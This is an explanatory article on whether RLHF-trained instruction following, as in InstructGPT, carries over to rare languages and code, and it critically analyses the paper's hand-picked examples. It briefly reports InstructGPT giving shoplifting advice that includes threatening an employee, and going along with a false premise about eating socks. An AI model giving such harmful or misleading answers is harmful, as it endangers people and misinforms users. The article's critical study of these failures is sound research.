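# How far instruction following trained with human feedback carries over to rare tasks and languages

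## How models are trained to follow instructions, and what counts as a new task or language

Instruction following is a language model's ability to do what a person asks in ordinary words, such as summarise an article or explain code. A model trained only to predict internet text does this unreliably, so developers train it further on human-written answers and on human judgements of the model's own answers. Most of this human feedback is in English and covers a limited range of tasks, but people use the finished models for many other tasks and in many other languages.

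In 2022 OpenAI presented InstructGPT, a set of models made in this way from its earlier model GPT-3. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, reported that InstructGPT also followed some instructions in languages other than English and about code, although both were very rare in the feedback. They concluded that the models "retain some alignment" on such tasks, where alignment means acting as the user intends. This is important because paying people to supervise every task a model performs would be too expensive.

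### What a base model does with an instruction

A base model is a language model before any training to follow instructions. It takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of these steps:

$$\pi_\phi(y\mid x)=\prod_{j=1}^{m}\pi_\phi(y_j\mid x,\,y_{<j})$$

Here $\phi$ stands for the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), $y_j$ for the $j$-th token of the answer, $y_{<j}$ for the tokens before it and $m$ for the answer's length. Pretraining, the long first stage, adjusts $\phi$ so that the model assigns a high probability to real text. That objective treats a request like any other sentence.

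OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which announced the InstructGPT models, traces GPT-3's unhelpful replies partly to its training objective of predicting text. In the post's example, GPT-3 was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and produced four similar requests, about gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. This is a reasonable prediction, because on a web page a sentence like that prompt could easily belong to a list of exercises.

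Early users of GPT-3 worked around the problem by writing text whose likeliest continuation was the answer they wanted. In one sample prompt that Ouyang and colleagues list, a parent says their second-grader asked what a passage means, gives the passage, and introduces a rephrasing in plain terms. The prompt ends there, leaving the model to write the rephrasing. This technique, called prompting, changes a model's behaviour through the text placed before the answer, without changing its weights. Few-shot prompting adds worked examples of the task.

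So GPT-3 could already do many of these tasks but did not reliably do them when simply asked. OpenAI describes the later training as a way to "unlock" abilities that were hard to reach by prompting, and the amounts of computation fit that description. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days (a petaflop/s-day is a day's work at a quadrillion operations per second), while the largest InstructGPT model took 4.9 for supervised training and 60 for reinforcement learning. If the description is right, InstructGPT learned its French in pretraining. The open question is whether learning to follow English instructions also makes it follow French ones.

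### The three stages

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) still presents the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), as the sequence that InstructGPT used: supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a reward model, then reinforcement learning. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, known as labellers, and took its prompts from them and from customers who had tried earlier versions of the models.

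| Stage | Training prompts | From labellers | From customers | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | An example answer |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 answers |
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | No labels |

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to assign high probability to the labellers' example answers, using the same next-token objective as in pretraining. The 12,725 prompts cover fewer distinct tasks than that, because labellers often wrote one general instruction with several worked examples, and OpenAI made several training prompts from each such instruction by choosing different examples to show.

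The reward model is a second network, which takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. OpenAI trained it on the rankings, after breaking each ranking into pairs, with this loss:

$$\text{loss}(\theta)=-\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\,E_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\Big[\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

In this formula, $\theta$ stands for the reward model's weights, $r_\theta(x,y)$ for the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $y_w$ for the answer the labeller preferred, $y_l$ for the other one, and $E$ for an average over the set of comparisons $D$. $K$ is the number of answers in the ranking and $\binom{K}{2}$ is the number of pairs they form, which is 6 for four answers and 36 for nine. The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the gap between two scores into the probability that a labeller prefers the higher-scoring answer, an assumption known as the Bradley–Terry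 model. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of one point gives 73% and two points give 88%. Training lowers the loss by raising the scores of preferred answers relative to those of rejected ones.

Ouyang and colleagues also tested how well reward models predict the choices of people whose rankings were not used in training. The models were 69.6% accurate for these people, compared with 72.4% for the people in the training set. Because the test varied the labellers and not the language, it provides little evidence about whether the models' scores stay accurate in another language.

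In the last stage the SFT model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the weights to raise the score while keeping each update small. The full objective, which training maximises, is:

$$E_{(x,y)\sim D_{\pi_\phi^{RL}}}\left[r_\theta(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi^{RL}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{SFT}(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,E_{x\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\Big[\log\pi_\phi^{RL}(x)\Big]$$

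The model in training is $\pi_\phi^{RL}$, and $\pi^{SFT}$ is a frozen copy from the end of SFT. The first average is over prompts from the PPO set, each paired with an answer that the model in training has just written. The logarithm is positive when that model gives the answer more probability than the frozen copy does. Its average over the model's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The coefficient $\beta$, which OpenAI set at 0.02, determines how heavily the model is penalized for moving away from the frozen copy.

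Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for using the penalty despite that drawback. It keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the model from producing only a few high-scoring answers. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, add that the text becomes less coherent without the penalty.

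The term with $\gamma$ gives the version its name, PPO-ptx. It trains the model to keep predicting text from $D_{\text{pretrain}}$, GPT-3's original training data. OpenAI set $\gamma$ to 27.8 and used eight pretraining examples for every answer the model wrote, to limit a loss of ability that RLHF otherwise caused on some standard tests. The model therefore trains again on whatever French and code the original data contain, but this term scores only how well it predicts that text, not whether it follows instructions. "InstructGPT" normally means the PPO-ptx models.

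### How training on one prompt changes the answer to another

During PPO, each training episode consists of one prompt, one answer and one reward. OpenAI ran 256,000 episodes on about 31,000 distinct prompts, so each prompt came up roughly eight times. The reward and the KL penalty are both computed only on the answers sampled for these prompts, so a request outside the set contributes to neither.

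A simple reinforcement-learning rule called REINFORCE, which Ahmadian and colleagues recommend in place of PPO, makes this easy to see. It moves the weights in the direction

$$E_{x\sim D,\;y\sim\pi_\phi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\phi\log\pi_\phi(y\mid x)\big]$$

where $D$ is now the set of training prompts, $R$ is the reward after the KL penalty, and the gradient $\nabla_\phi\log\pi_\phi(y\mid x)$ is the change of weights that would most increase the probability of $y$. If no Yoruba prompt is in $D$, no part of the sum concerns Yoruba. But the model uses the same weights for every language, so an update that an English prompt causes can still alter the reply to a Yoruba one. For a small step of size $\eta$, the change in the log-probability of some other answer $y'$ to some other prompt $x'$ is approximately

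$$\eta\,R(x,y)\;\nabla_\phi\log\pi_\phi(y'\mid x')\cdot\nabla_\phi\log\pi_\phi(y\mid x)$$

The dot product measures how similarly the model uses its weights on the two prompts. It can be positive, near zero or negative, and the training objective does not determine which. The method therefore does not guarantee good behaviour on an untrained language, so that behaviour has to be measured.

When a kind of prompt is rare in training rather than absent, the reward model also has to generalize to it. A French request in the PPO set, for example, gets its score from a reward model trained on very few French comparisons. The language model can learn something useful from that score only if the reward model's scoring carries over to French.

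Later experiments mostly replace PPO with one of two simpler methods. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) has the model write several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the others. It raises the probability of answers above this average and lowers that of answers below it. Like PPO, it works online, scoring new answers from the model as training goes on.

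Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) needs no separate reward model and no fresh answers. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the best solution of the KL-penalised problem lets one write the reward in terms of the language model's own probabilities, which gives a loss that uses the stored comparisons directly:

$$-E_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

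The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is normally the SFT model. The update makes preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely, and it is strongest where the current model ranks the pair wrongly. "Preference training" here means any of these methods. The point about shared weights applies to all of them, since DPO also averages only over the prompts in its data.

### Rare in which data?

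A language can be scarce in the pretraining text, the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) examples or the preference data, and a model's success or failure in that language supports different conclusions in each case. French, the programming language Python and Yoruba (spoken by tens of millions of people, mostly in Nigeria) illustrate these differences.

French is plentiful on the web but was rare in OpenAI's feedback. Ouyang and colleagues ran an automatic language classifier over about 110,000 instructions. It labelled around 96% of them as English, and they thought the true share might be 99% or more because the classifier made mistakes. That leaves at most some 4,400 instructions, and perhaps fewer than 1,100, for the 36 other languages they name. These include French, but they do not say how many French prompts each stage had. Comparisons may have been even rarer than prompts, because labellers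 were told to skip items outside their expertise, though they sometimes used a translation service for simple ones.

Python, like French, is common online but rare in the human feedback. Requests about Python code, however, are usually in English. A model that explains a Python function is therefore following a familiar kind of instruction on unfamiliar material, and does not have to interpret a request in an unfamiliar language.

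Yoruba is a low-resource language, meaning that little text is available for pretraining. It is also missing from the list of languages in OpenAI's feedback, but the classifier makes errors, so this is only weak evidence that the feedback contained no Yoruba. When a model answers a Yoruba request badly, its instruction following may not have carried over, or it may be too weak in Yoruba to answer well. Weak language ability is a much less likely explanation when a model fails in French.

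Researchers use "unseen" to refer to different stages of training. In *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024) started from Aya 23 8B, a model that had already gone through pretraining and SFT in 23 languages. They then ran preference training on several data mixtures, including one in English only and one in English, Vietnamese, German, Turkish and Portuguese. French counts as unseen in both mixtures, even though the model had already been trained on French instructions during SFT. An improvement in French would show that preference training carries over between languages, but not whether a model can learn to follow French instructions with hardly any French examples, which is closer to what OpenAI claimed.

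New tasks are harder to define than new languages. OpenAI sorted its prompts into ten kinds of use, with open-ended generation at 45.6% and summarisation at 4.2%, and had no separate category for code. Summarising code therefore combines a task that was in the training data with material that was scarce there. The main InstructGPT test set contained prompts from customers who were absent from the training data, so it tested new users with much the same sorts of request. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024) tested models on tasks somewhat further from the training data. They trained models to summarise Reddit posts and tested them on news articles, and they tested instruction-following models on requests with several dependent steps. "New" can mean any of these, and a result on tasks close to the training data may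 not hold for tasks further from it.

### What an answer has to get right

Suppose that someone pastes in a health leaflet and asks, in Yoruba, for a two-sentence summary in Yoruba. A good reply depends on six things:

- The model has to understand the request, and not take it for a request to translate, say.
- It has to attempt the task. GPT-3's reply about the moon landing fails at this point.
- It has to answer in Yoruba. InstructGPT often replied in English to instructions in other languages.
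- It has to meet the stated constraints, here two sentences.
- The summary has to be correct and contain nothing that the leaflet does not support.
- It has to avoid harm, for instance by not encouraging a dangerous dose of a medicine.

OpenAI's labellers gave each answer an overall grade from 1 to 7 and ticked boxes to record specific features. One box recorded a failure to follow the correct instruction, whether the model misunderstood it or did not try. Others recorded whether the answer met an explicit constraint, made up facts or gave harmful advice. No box covered the language of the reply.

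Many later studies report a win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers one model's answer to another's. Dang and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, and Kirk and colleagues used GPT-4. A win rate combines all six items into one preference, so a model can raise its score by writing more clearly even if it replies in the wrong language as often as before. A multiple-choice test has the opposite weakness, since it gives almost no evidence of whether the model would write a usable reply.

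Avoiding harm can also conflict with doing what the user asked. OpenAI told its labellers to prioritize helpfulness to the user during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. Ouyang and colleagues write that perhaps the models' greatest limitation is that they mostly follow instructions even when doing so could cause harm. If InstructGPT had followed French instructions as readily as English ones, it would also have followed harmful French instructions, and a researcher who measured only whether it followed instructions would have counted those replies as successes.

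## The 2022 InstructGPT examples, and what hand-picked examples can show

The claim that InstructGPT models "retain some alignment" on rare kinds of request rests on one short passage and four sample prompts, two in the main text and two in an appendix. Ouyang and colleagues describe this as a qualitative probe, meaning they tried some requests and read the answers without counting successes. They chose the prompts to illustrate particular behaviours but did not select among the outputs. Every InstructGPT sample comes from the PPO-ptx version of the largest model, which has 175 billion weights, and appears beside an answer from GPT-3 at the same size.

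### A French story and a Swedish one

The first prompt is a request in French for a short story about a frog that travels through time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 replied with three more writing assignments in French, including one about a child whose imaginary friend lets him travel through time. It made the same mistake in the moon-landing example. InstructGPT wrote a story in which a lost, tired frog jumps into a time machine and lands in an ancient city on a starry night.

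The main text includes only the opening of the story. In the full version, the frog crosses the Roman forum, jumps through time again and reaches Greece in the last sentence. The narration switches from past to present tense after the second paragraph. The story is clumsy, but it follows the user's request and is in the right language.

Open-ended writing was the most common kind of request in OpenAI's data, and the instructions for labellers give "Write a story about a wise frog" as an example of an explicit instruction. The French prompt therefore changes the language but keeps the task almost the same, which makes the example easier to interpret. It gives no evidence about requests where both the language and the task are unusual.

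The prompt also names French as the language of the story, which makes the test easier. A Swedish prompt in the appendix asks for nearly the same story without naming a language. InstructGPT wrote the story, but in English, except for two uses of the Swedish word *groda* (frog). GPT-3 stayed in Swedish but wrote more writing exercises instead of the story.

The two examples don't show whether InstructGPT replies in the user's language only when the user names it. The French prompt names its language and the Swedish one doesn't, but the prompts are also in different languages, and either difference could explain the result. Testing this would require removing "en français" from the French prompt, adding the equivalent to the Swedish one, and sampling each version many times. Ouyang and colleagues report no such comparison.

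In the caption to the French example, they write that the model "sometimes" answers in English, but in the main text they write that it "often" does. Neither word gives a rate, so a Swedish user might meet the problem one time in five or four times in five. Later studies measure the rate directly as output-language agreement, the share of answers in the language the user wrote in or asked for.

### Two questions about code

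The other prompt in the main text shows a nine-line Python function and asks, in English, what the list C in it is for. The function computes the binomial coefficient $\binom{n}{r}$, the number of ways to choose $r$ things from $n$. It does so by building up Pascal's triangle one row at a time, using the rule

$$\binom{i}{j}=\binom{i-1}{j}+\binom{i-1}{j-1}$$

The list C holds the current row, cut off after entry $r$. For $n=4$ and $r=2$ it develops like this:

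| After pass | C[0] | C[1] | C[2] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 6 |

The function then returns the last entry, 6, which is the number of ways to choose two things from four.

InstructGPT answered that C stores values of the binomial coefficient while the function goes through the values of n and r. That is the main idea, but n and r stay fixed, and the loops run over two other variables, i and j. InstructGPT also wrote that C stores the result in the function's return value, but the function just returns one entry of C. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the answer is not quite correct but don't identify the error.

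GPT-3 produced four multiple-choice options, all wrong, and chose none. But according to the caption, GPT-3 answers this question about 50% of the time. This is the only rate given for any behaviour in the probe, and it comes with no sample size, no indication of whether wrong answers counted, and no matching figure for InstructGPT.

A second sample from GPT-3 would have had about a 50% chance of containing an answer. If both models answered half the time, one sample from each would still show InstructGPT answering and GPT-3 failing in a quarter of cases. Ouyang and colleagues write that InstructGPT answers questions about code "reliably", so they evidently believe it answers much more often than GPT-3. They may well be right, but this pair of outputs is weak evidence for it.

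The second code example, in the appendix, favours InstructGPT less. The task is to describe a function that finds prime numbers with a sieve, which strikes out the multiples of each prime and keeps what remains. GPT-3 explained the sieve correctly at first but later mistook the square-root function for one that returns a prime. InstructGPT went through the code in order but left out the striking-out step. A function that did only what InstructGPT described would list every number from 2 upwards as prime.

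GPT-3 attempted the task here, perhaps because the prompt ends with the word "Description:", which makes a description the natural continuation. The other three prompts had no such cue, and none of the four included the introductory text or worked examples that experienced GPT-3 users relied on. Ouyang and colleagues say that GPT-3 can perform these tasks with more careful prompting, so the examples compare how the two models respond to a plain request.

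The sampling temperature also differed. Temperature, $T$, controls how strongly a model favours likelier tokens when it picks each token at random. The sampler raises every probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales. At $T=0.7$, a token that was twice as likely as another becomes about 2.7 times as likely. Ouyang and colleagues used $T=1$ for InstructGPT and $T=0.7$ for GPT-3, because GPT-3 does badly at high temperatures. They consider this difference a slight disadvantage for InstructGPT.

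### How much of the feedback was in other languages

OpenAI did not train on all of the roughly 1,100 to 4,400 non-English instructions in its data. The three training sets together hold 77,076 prompts, which comes close to the classifier's total of 110,000 only if you add the prompts that OpenAI held back to check progress. If non-English prompts made up the same share of every set, the training prompts would break down as follows.

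| Stage | All training prompts | Non-English, if 1% | Non-English, if 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12,725 | 127 | 509 |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 332 | 1,328 |
| PPO | 31,144 | 311 | 1,246 |

That makes between about 770 and 3,080 prompts, or an average of 21 to 86 for each of the 36 languages. French presumably had more prompts than Tibetan, which is also on the list.

These shares are tiny, but OpenAI used each PPO prompt about eight times, so between 2,560 and 10,240 training episodes would have started from a request in another language and ended with a score. The languages the classifier found include French and Swedish. Ouyang and colleagues refer in one place to inputs that people "did not directly supervise" and in another to tasks with very little direct supervision. The second description fits French much better. A few hundred examples might have been enough to teach the model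 directly to answer French requests, and OpenAI had no otherwise identical model trained without those examples to compare it with.

The quality of this supervision is uncertain too, since labellers sometimes relied on a translation service. A translation lets a labeller check that a story contains a frog and ends up in Greece, but it can hide bad grammar. If the model replied to a Swedish request in English, the labeller could read the reply without translation and might have marked it down less than a Swedish speaker would. This is a guess, but it would help explain why InstructGPT so often switched to English. Nineteen labellers answered a voluntary survey, and none of the ten nationalities they gave was French or Swedish.

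OpenAI's researchers gave no count for code, stating only that it was a tiny minority of the data. Some questions about code probably reached the training set. To illustrate what customers sent, the researchers wrote sample prompts modelled on real ones, and one gives a piece of Java and asks which programming language it is in.

### From one success to a rate

A model would not write a coherent French story about a time-travelling frog by accident, so InstructGPT could follow at least one French instruction. A single failure is much weaker evidence that a model can't do a task. GPT-3 gave a useless list of options in one example, but it answers the same question half the time.

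Knowing that a model can do something is different from knowing how often it does. Suppose that a model follows a fraction $p$ of French requests and that someone tests it on $n$ requests drawn at random. The probability that it follows all of them is $p^n$. If all $n$ do succeed, one can rule out, at the usual 95% level, every value of $p$ that would make such a run less than 5% likely. The lowest value that survives is the solution of $p^n=0.05$:

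$$p_{\text{low}}=0.05^{1/n}$$

| Successes in a row, no failures | Lowest success rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 20 | 86% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |

If the frog story had been chosen at random from French requests, it would show, with 95% confidence, only that InstructGPT follows at least 5% of them. To show with the same confidence that it follows at least 95%, the researchers would have needed 59 random requests with no failures.

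Mixed results from so few examples are even less informative. If we treat the French and Swedish stories as two random tests of whether InstructGPT replies in the user's language, with one success and one failure, the same method gives a lower limit of 2.5% and an upper limit of 97.5% on the success rate.

Hand-picked prompts do not support even these bounds, because the formula assumes prompts chosen at random. If a model follows only one French request in ten, a researcher who tries 20 has a chance of $1-0.9^{20}$, or about 88%, of finding at least one success. That success, once published, would look the same as one from a model that nearly always succeeds. How much a reader can learn from an example therefore depends on how many prompts the researchers tried. Ouyang and colleagues do not give that number for the French or code prompts, but elsewhere in the same appendix they say that,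 for a set of ordinary labeller-written tasks, they selected 5 prompts out of 15 to show a range.

GPT-3's 50% describes repeated attempts at one question about one function. A model could answer that question every time and still fail on most other questions about code. Estimating a rate for French requests in general requires many different requests, ideally ones that French speakers sent.

OpenAI may have had enough data to roughly estimate the success rate in languages other than English. Its main test set held 3,196 prompts from real customers, and if 1% to 4% were in other languages, there were 32 to 128 of them. A success rate measured on 100 such prompts would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points. But labellers who could read those languages would have had to grade the answers, which is presumably part of the reason nobody reported a rate.

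The researchers had used the model far more than four samples can show. They summarised that experience with words like "reliably" and "often", and their judgement deserves some weight because they knew the system well. But another team can't check these descriptions or use them to tell whether a later model does better.

### What the examples leave open

InstructGPT may have succeeded because English feedback taught it a habit of answering requests that applies in any language, or it may have succeeded mostly because of the few hundred French and Swedish prompts. The examples are equally consistent with both explanations, and even a precise success rate would not have shown which was right. The difference matters a great deal for a language with no feedback.

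The examples also don't show which stage of training was responsible, because they all come from the final PPO-ptx model. If the SFT model, which was fine-tuned only on the example answers, already wrote French stories on request, then the reward model and reinforcement learning added little here; if it didn't, they were essential. The additional training on GPT-3's original data could also have helped by preserving the model's French. Samples from the SFT and plain PPO models on the same prompts would have narrowed this down with little extra work.

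French and Swedish both have plenty of text on the web. The classifier also found prompts in Swahili and Malayalam, but there are no sample outputs for them, so the examples don't show how InstructGPT behaves in low-resource languages.

In the conference version of the paper, Ouyang and colleagues call a model aligned if it is helpful, truthful and harmless. The French example tests almost nothing except helpfulness, because a frog story has few facts to get wrong and is unlikely to hurt anyone. In English, OpenAI measured how often the models made up information in tasks such as summarisation, and found rates of 21% for InstructGPT and 41% for GPT-3. No such figure exists for InstructGPT's French summaries.

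One can't assume that helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness occur together, because they didn't always do so even in English. Asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, GPT-3 produced four other questions, while InstructGPT gave practical advice that included switching bar codes and threatening an employee. InstructGPT was doing roughly what its training rewarded, since labellers put helpfulness first during training. The French story is an example of alignment if "alignment" means doing what the user intends, but if the term also includes truthfulness and harmlessness, the claim goes well beyond the examples.

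There are theoretical reasons for caution as well. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, point out that human feedback covers a minuscule share of all the prompts a model could receive. Many different reward models fit that feedback perfectly and disagree about everything else. In the idealised solution of the training problem, the probability of an answer is

$$\pi(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r_\theta(x,y)/\beta}$$

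where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before reinforcement learning. With OpenAI's $\beta$ of 0.02, an error of only 0.1 in one answer's score would change its odds against another answer by a factor of $e^5$, or about 148. Real training stops well short of this solution, and PPO-ptx adds a further term, so the true effect would be smaller.

Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that on prompts unlike those in the feedback, the trained model may end up arbitrarily far from what people prefer. One good French answer does not refute this, since their argument is about what can go wrong, not how often it does. The example is still somewhat encouraging because it shows that unfamiliar prompts don't always lead to bad answers.

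### False premises: a rare kind of prompt that went badly

Another example in the same part of the paper points the other way. Asked "Why is it important to eat socks after meditating?", InstructGPT first wrote that there is no clear answer. It then offered several theories, including one, attributed to unnamed experts, that eating a sock helps the brain return from its altered state. It mentioned a lack of scientific evidence only near the end. GPT-3's answer was a mock-mystical dialogue about enlightenment and smelly feet.

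OpenAI's instructions for the final evaluations cover almost exactly this mistake, using the example of a question about why Hillary Clinton went to jail. A good answer should refute the premise, and an answer saying that the matter is "not totally clear" is misleading. InstructGPT's opening line about the socks is evasive in the same way.

Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the model goes along with false premises because few training prompts contained them, and that it generalises poorly to such prompts. But the French example is impressive because French was also rare in training. Their explanation therefore leaves open why having too few examples would cause a failure on socks but not in French.

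One possible explanation is that the model applied the same habit to both prompts, which was to give people what they ask for. Training had rewarded this habit on thousands of English examples, and it suited the French request for a story. The question with a false premise required an objection, which a strong habit of doing what is asked would make less likely. The paper contains no experiment that tests this explanation, and two hand-picked prompts are far too few to settle it.

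Other mistakes in the same passage are consistent with a learned habit being applied too widely. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody can accurately predict the result, and listed the relevant factors before saying that the pumpkin might be obliterated. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this is partly because they told labellers to reward humility about what one knows. If so, the reward model learned to favour hedging even when the answer is obvious.

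Rarity doesn't fully explain the failures either. InstructGPT also did worse on instructions with several explicit constraints, such as a request for ten films made in the 1930s and set in France. Yet about 26% of the reward model's training prompts contained an explicit constraint. Perhaps combinations of constraints were rare even though single ones were common, or the task is simply hard. Either way, how often a kind of request appeared in the feedback is a poor guide to how the model will handle it.

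Ouyang and colleagues propose to address the problems with false premises and hedging through adversarial data collection, in which labellers look for prompts that make the model fail and OpenAI adds corrected examples to the training data. That might well work, but it requires paying people to supervise the problem cases directly, and the French result had raised the hope that such supervision would often be unnecessary.

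### Why the result attracted attention

OpenAI included a few unquantified examples among its main findings because it hoped that instruction following would carry over to tasks humans had not supervised. Supervising every task would cost too much. For example, matching the reward model's 33,207 prompts in each of the 36 other languages would take about 1.2 million more prompts. If instruction following carries over, a developer can skip most of this work. Ouyang and colleagues say that more research should establish how well this generalisation scales as models become more capable.

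A probe is a sensible start for that purpose. A researcher can try a French prompt in a minute, before anyone has recruited French-speaking labellers or decided what counts as a success. Reading the outputs also catches problems that nobody thought to measure. The labelling form had no box for the language of a reply, so the overall grades alone could not have revealed that InstructGPT kept switching to English. But the examples are not enough for deciding whether to do without French labellers, because a developer making that decision needs to know how often the model fails French users, and how badly.

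The qualifications also became harder to find as the claim spread. In the original text, Ouyang and colleagues give three important ones: they did not track these behaviours quantitatively, the model often replied in English, and GPT-3 could do the same tasks with careful prompting. In the conference version, they leave all three out of the main text and move the examples to an appendix. They keep the statement that the models retain some alignment and still describe the evidence as qualitative.

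A year later, *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a paper on image generators, cited the result in stronger terms, saying that fine-tuning almost entirely in English "has been shown to improve capabilities in other languages". The paper treats this as a puzzle, because one would expect fine-tuning to affect mainly the kinds of prompts used in it. This motivated a similar test on images. The researchers fine-tuned an image model on prompts built from 45 animals and 3 activities, and found that the effects extended to other animals, to everyday objects and, in one setting, to new activities such as taking an exam. Like OpenAI, they illustrate this with sample outputs.

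The InstructGPT examples led to useful work elsewhere, but OpenAI claimed that the model more readily used abilities GPT-3 already had, not that the training would "improve capabilities". The only ability involving another language that OpenAI measured was translation from French into English, which it tested on 1,500 sentence pairs. It used BLEU, a score of how closely a translation's wording matches a human one. With only an instruction, GPT-3 scored 38.9 and InstructGPT 34.3, and with 15 worked examples they scored 39.9 and 36.8. InstructGPT therefore did worse than the model it came from, but the instruction was in English, so the test does not measure whether a model follows French instructions.

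## Comparisons with prompted base models

Ouyang and colleagues say that GPT-3 could do the French and code tasks with careful prompting. The more this is true, the less credit the human feedback deserves. If a well-chosen prompt a few lines long gets a base model to write the frog story, training mainly saved French users from having to find that prompt, but if no prompt works, training gave the model a new ability.

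A comparison with a base model that sees only the bare request can't separate these cases. The more useful quantity is the gain over the best prompt. Let $s_T(\ell)$ be the tuned model's success rate on requests in language $\ell$, and $s_B(\ell,p)$ the base model's rate when the text $p$ comes before each request. The gain is then

$$G(\ell)=s_T(\ell)-\max_p\,s_B(\ell,p)$$

Researchers can't try every prompt, so they give the base model the best one they have found. Because a better prompt may exist, the measured gain from training with human feedback is an upper limit on the true gain, apart from sampling error.

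### An hour of prompt writing

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI included a prompted version of GPT-3 in their main evaluation. They put a fixed few-shot prefix before every user's instruction to get the model to follow instructions. To find the prefix, two of the researchers held a competition in which each spent an hour experimenting with GPT-3 and submitted two candidates. The winning prefix was the one that gave GPT-3's answers the highest reward-model score on a set of validation prompts.

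Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to plain GPT-3 85 ± 3% of the time, and to GPT-3 with the prefix 71 ± 4% of the time. For a rough comparison, the Bradley–Terry assumption behind the reward model converts a preference rate $p$ into a difference in quality of $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 1.73 for 85% and 0.90 for 71%. On that scale, the prefix closed about half of the gap between GPT-3 and InstructGPT, or between 28% and 64% at the extremes of the error margins.

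The prefix closed a lot of the gap for two hours' work and four candidates, and a longer search might have closed more. OpenAI also fine-tuned copies of GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks with instructions, using about 900,000 examples from each. Labellers rated these copies about as highly as GPT-3 with the prefix. But InstructGPT kept a clear advantage over GPT-3 with OpenAI's best prompt, with labellers preferring it 71% of the time.

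Most test prompts came from customers who were writing for early InstructGPT models, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that this probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. So they ran a second evaluation on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3. These often set up a pattern for the model to continue, such as a numbered list of baby names that breaks off after the second name. OpenAI left out its own prefix because the customers had already written these prompts to suit GPT-3. InstructGPT's lead stayed about the same, although the larger PPO-ptx models did slightly worse.

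None of these figures is a test of the claim about rare languages. If 4% of the test prompts were in languages other than English, InstructGPT could have won all of those comparisons or none of them, and the overall rate would differ by only four percentage points, which is the size of the error margin on the 71%. The researchers chose the prefix for its average score on mostly English prompts, so it may have been a poor choice for French. They give no success rate for a prefix written for French.

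A prompt that suits one model may also harm another's performance. On TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tempt people into common misconceptions, OpenAI gave GPT-3 and InstructGPT six sample questions with answers. GPT-3 then gave a true and informative answer 25% of the time and InstructGPT 69%. When OpenAI added an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain, the rates were 24% and 32%. The gap shrank mostly because InstructGPT's true but uninformative answers rose from 2% to 30%. A comparison using only the longer prompt would have suggested that the training made little difference.

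### Abilities that RLHF reduced

InstructGPT's training also made it worse than GPT-3 at some tasks. OpenAI calls this an "alignment tax", meaning a loss of other abilities that comes from training a model to behave as users intend. The loss was largest in the plain PPO models, which trained on some of GPT-3's original data in the supervised stage but none during reinforcement learning. The scores below are for the largest models, with worked examples in the prompt.

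| Test | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx | Share of loss restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation from French to English (BLEU) | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 | 76% |
| SQuADv2: questions about a passage (F1) | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 | All |
| DROP: reasoning about numbers in a passage (F1) | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 | 74% |
| HellaSwag: choosing how a text continues (accuracy) | 79.1% | 75.9% | 82.0% | More than all |

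F1 measures the word overlap between an answer and the correct one. The last column compares PPO-ptx with plain PPO to show how much the pretraining updates helped. They helped less without worked examples. In French translation, the score fell from 38.9 to 24.2 with plain PPO and recovered to 34.3 with PPO-ptx, so the updates restored 69% of the loss. On DROP, they restored only about 15%.

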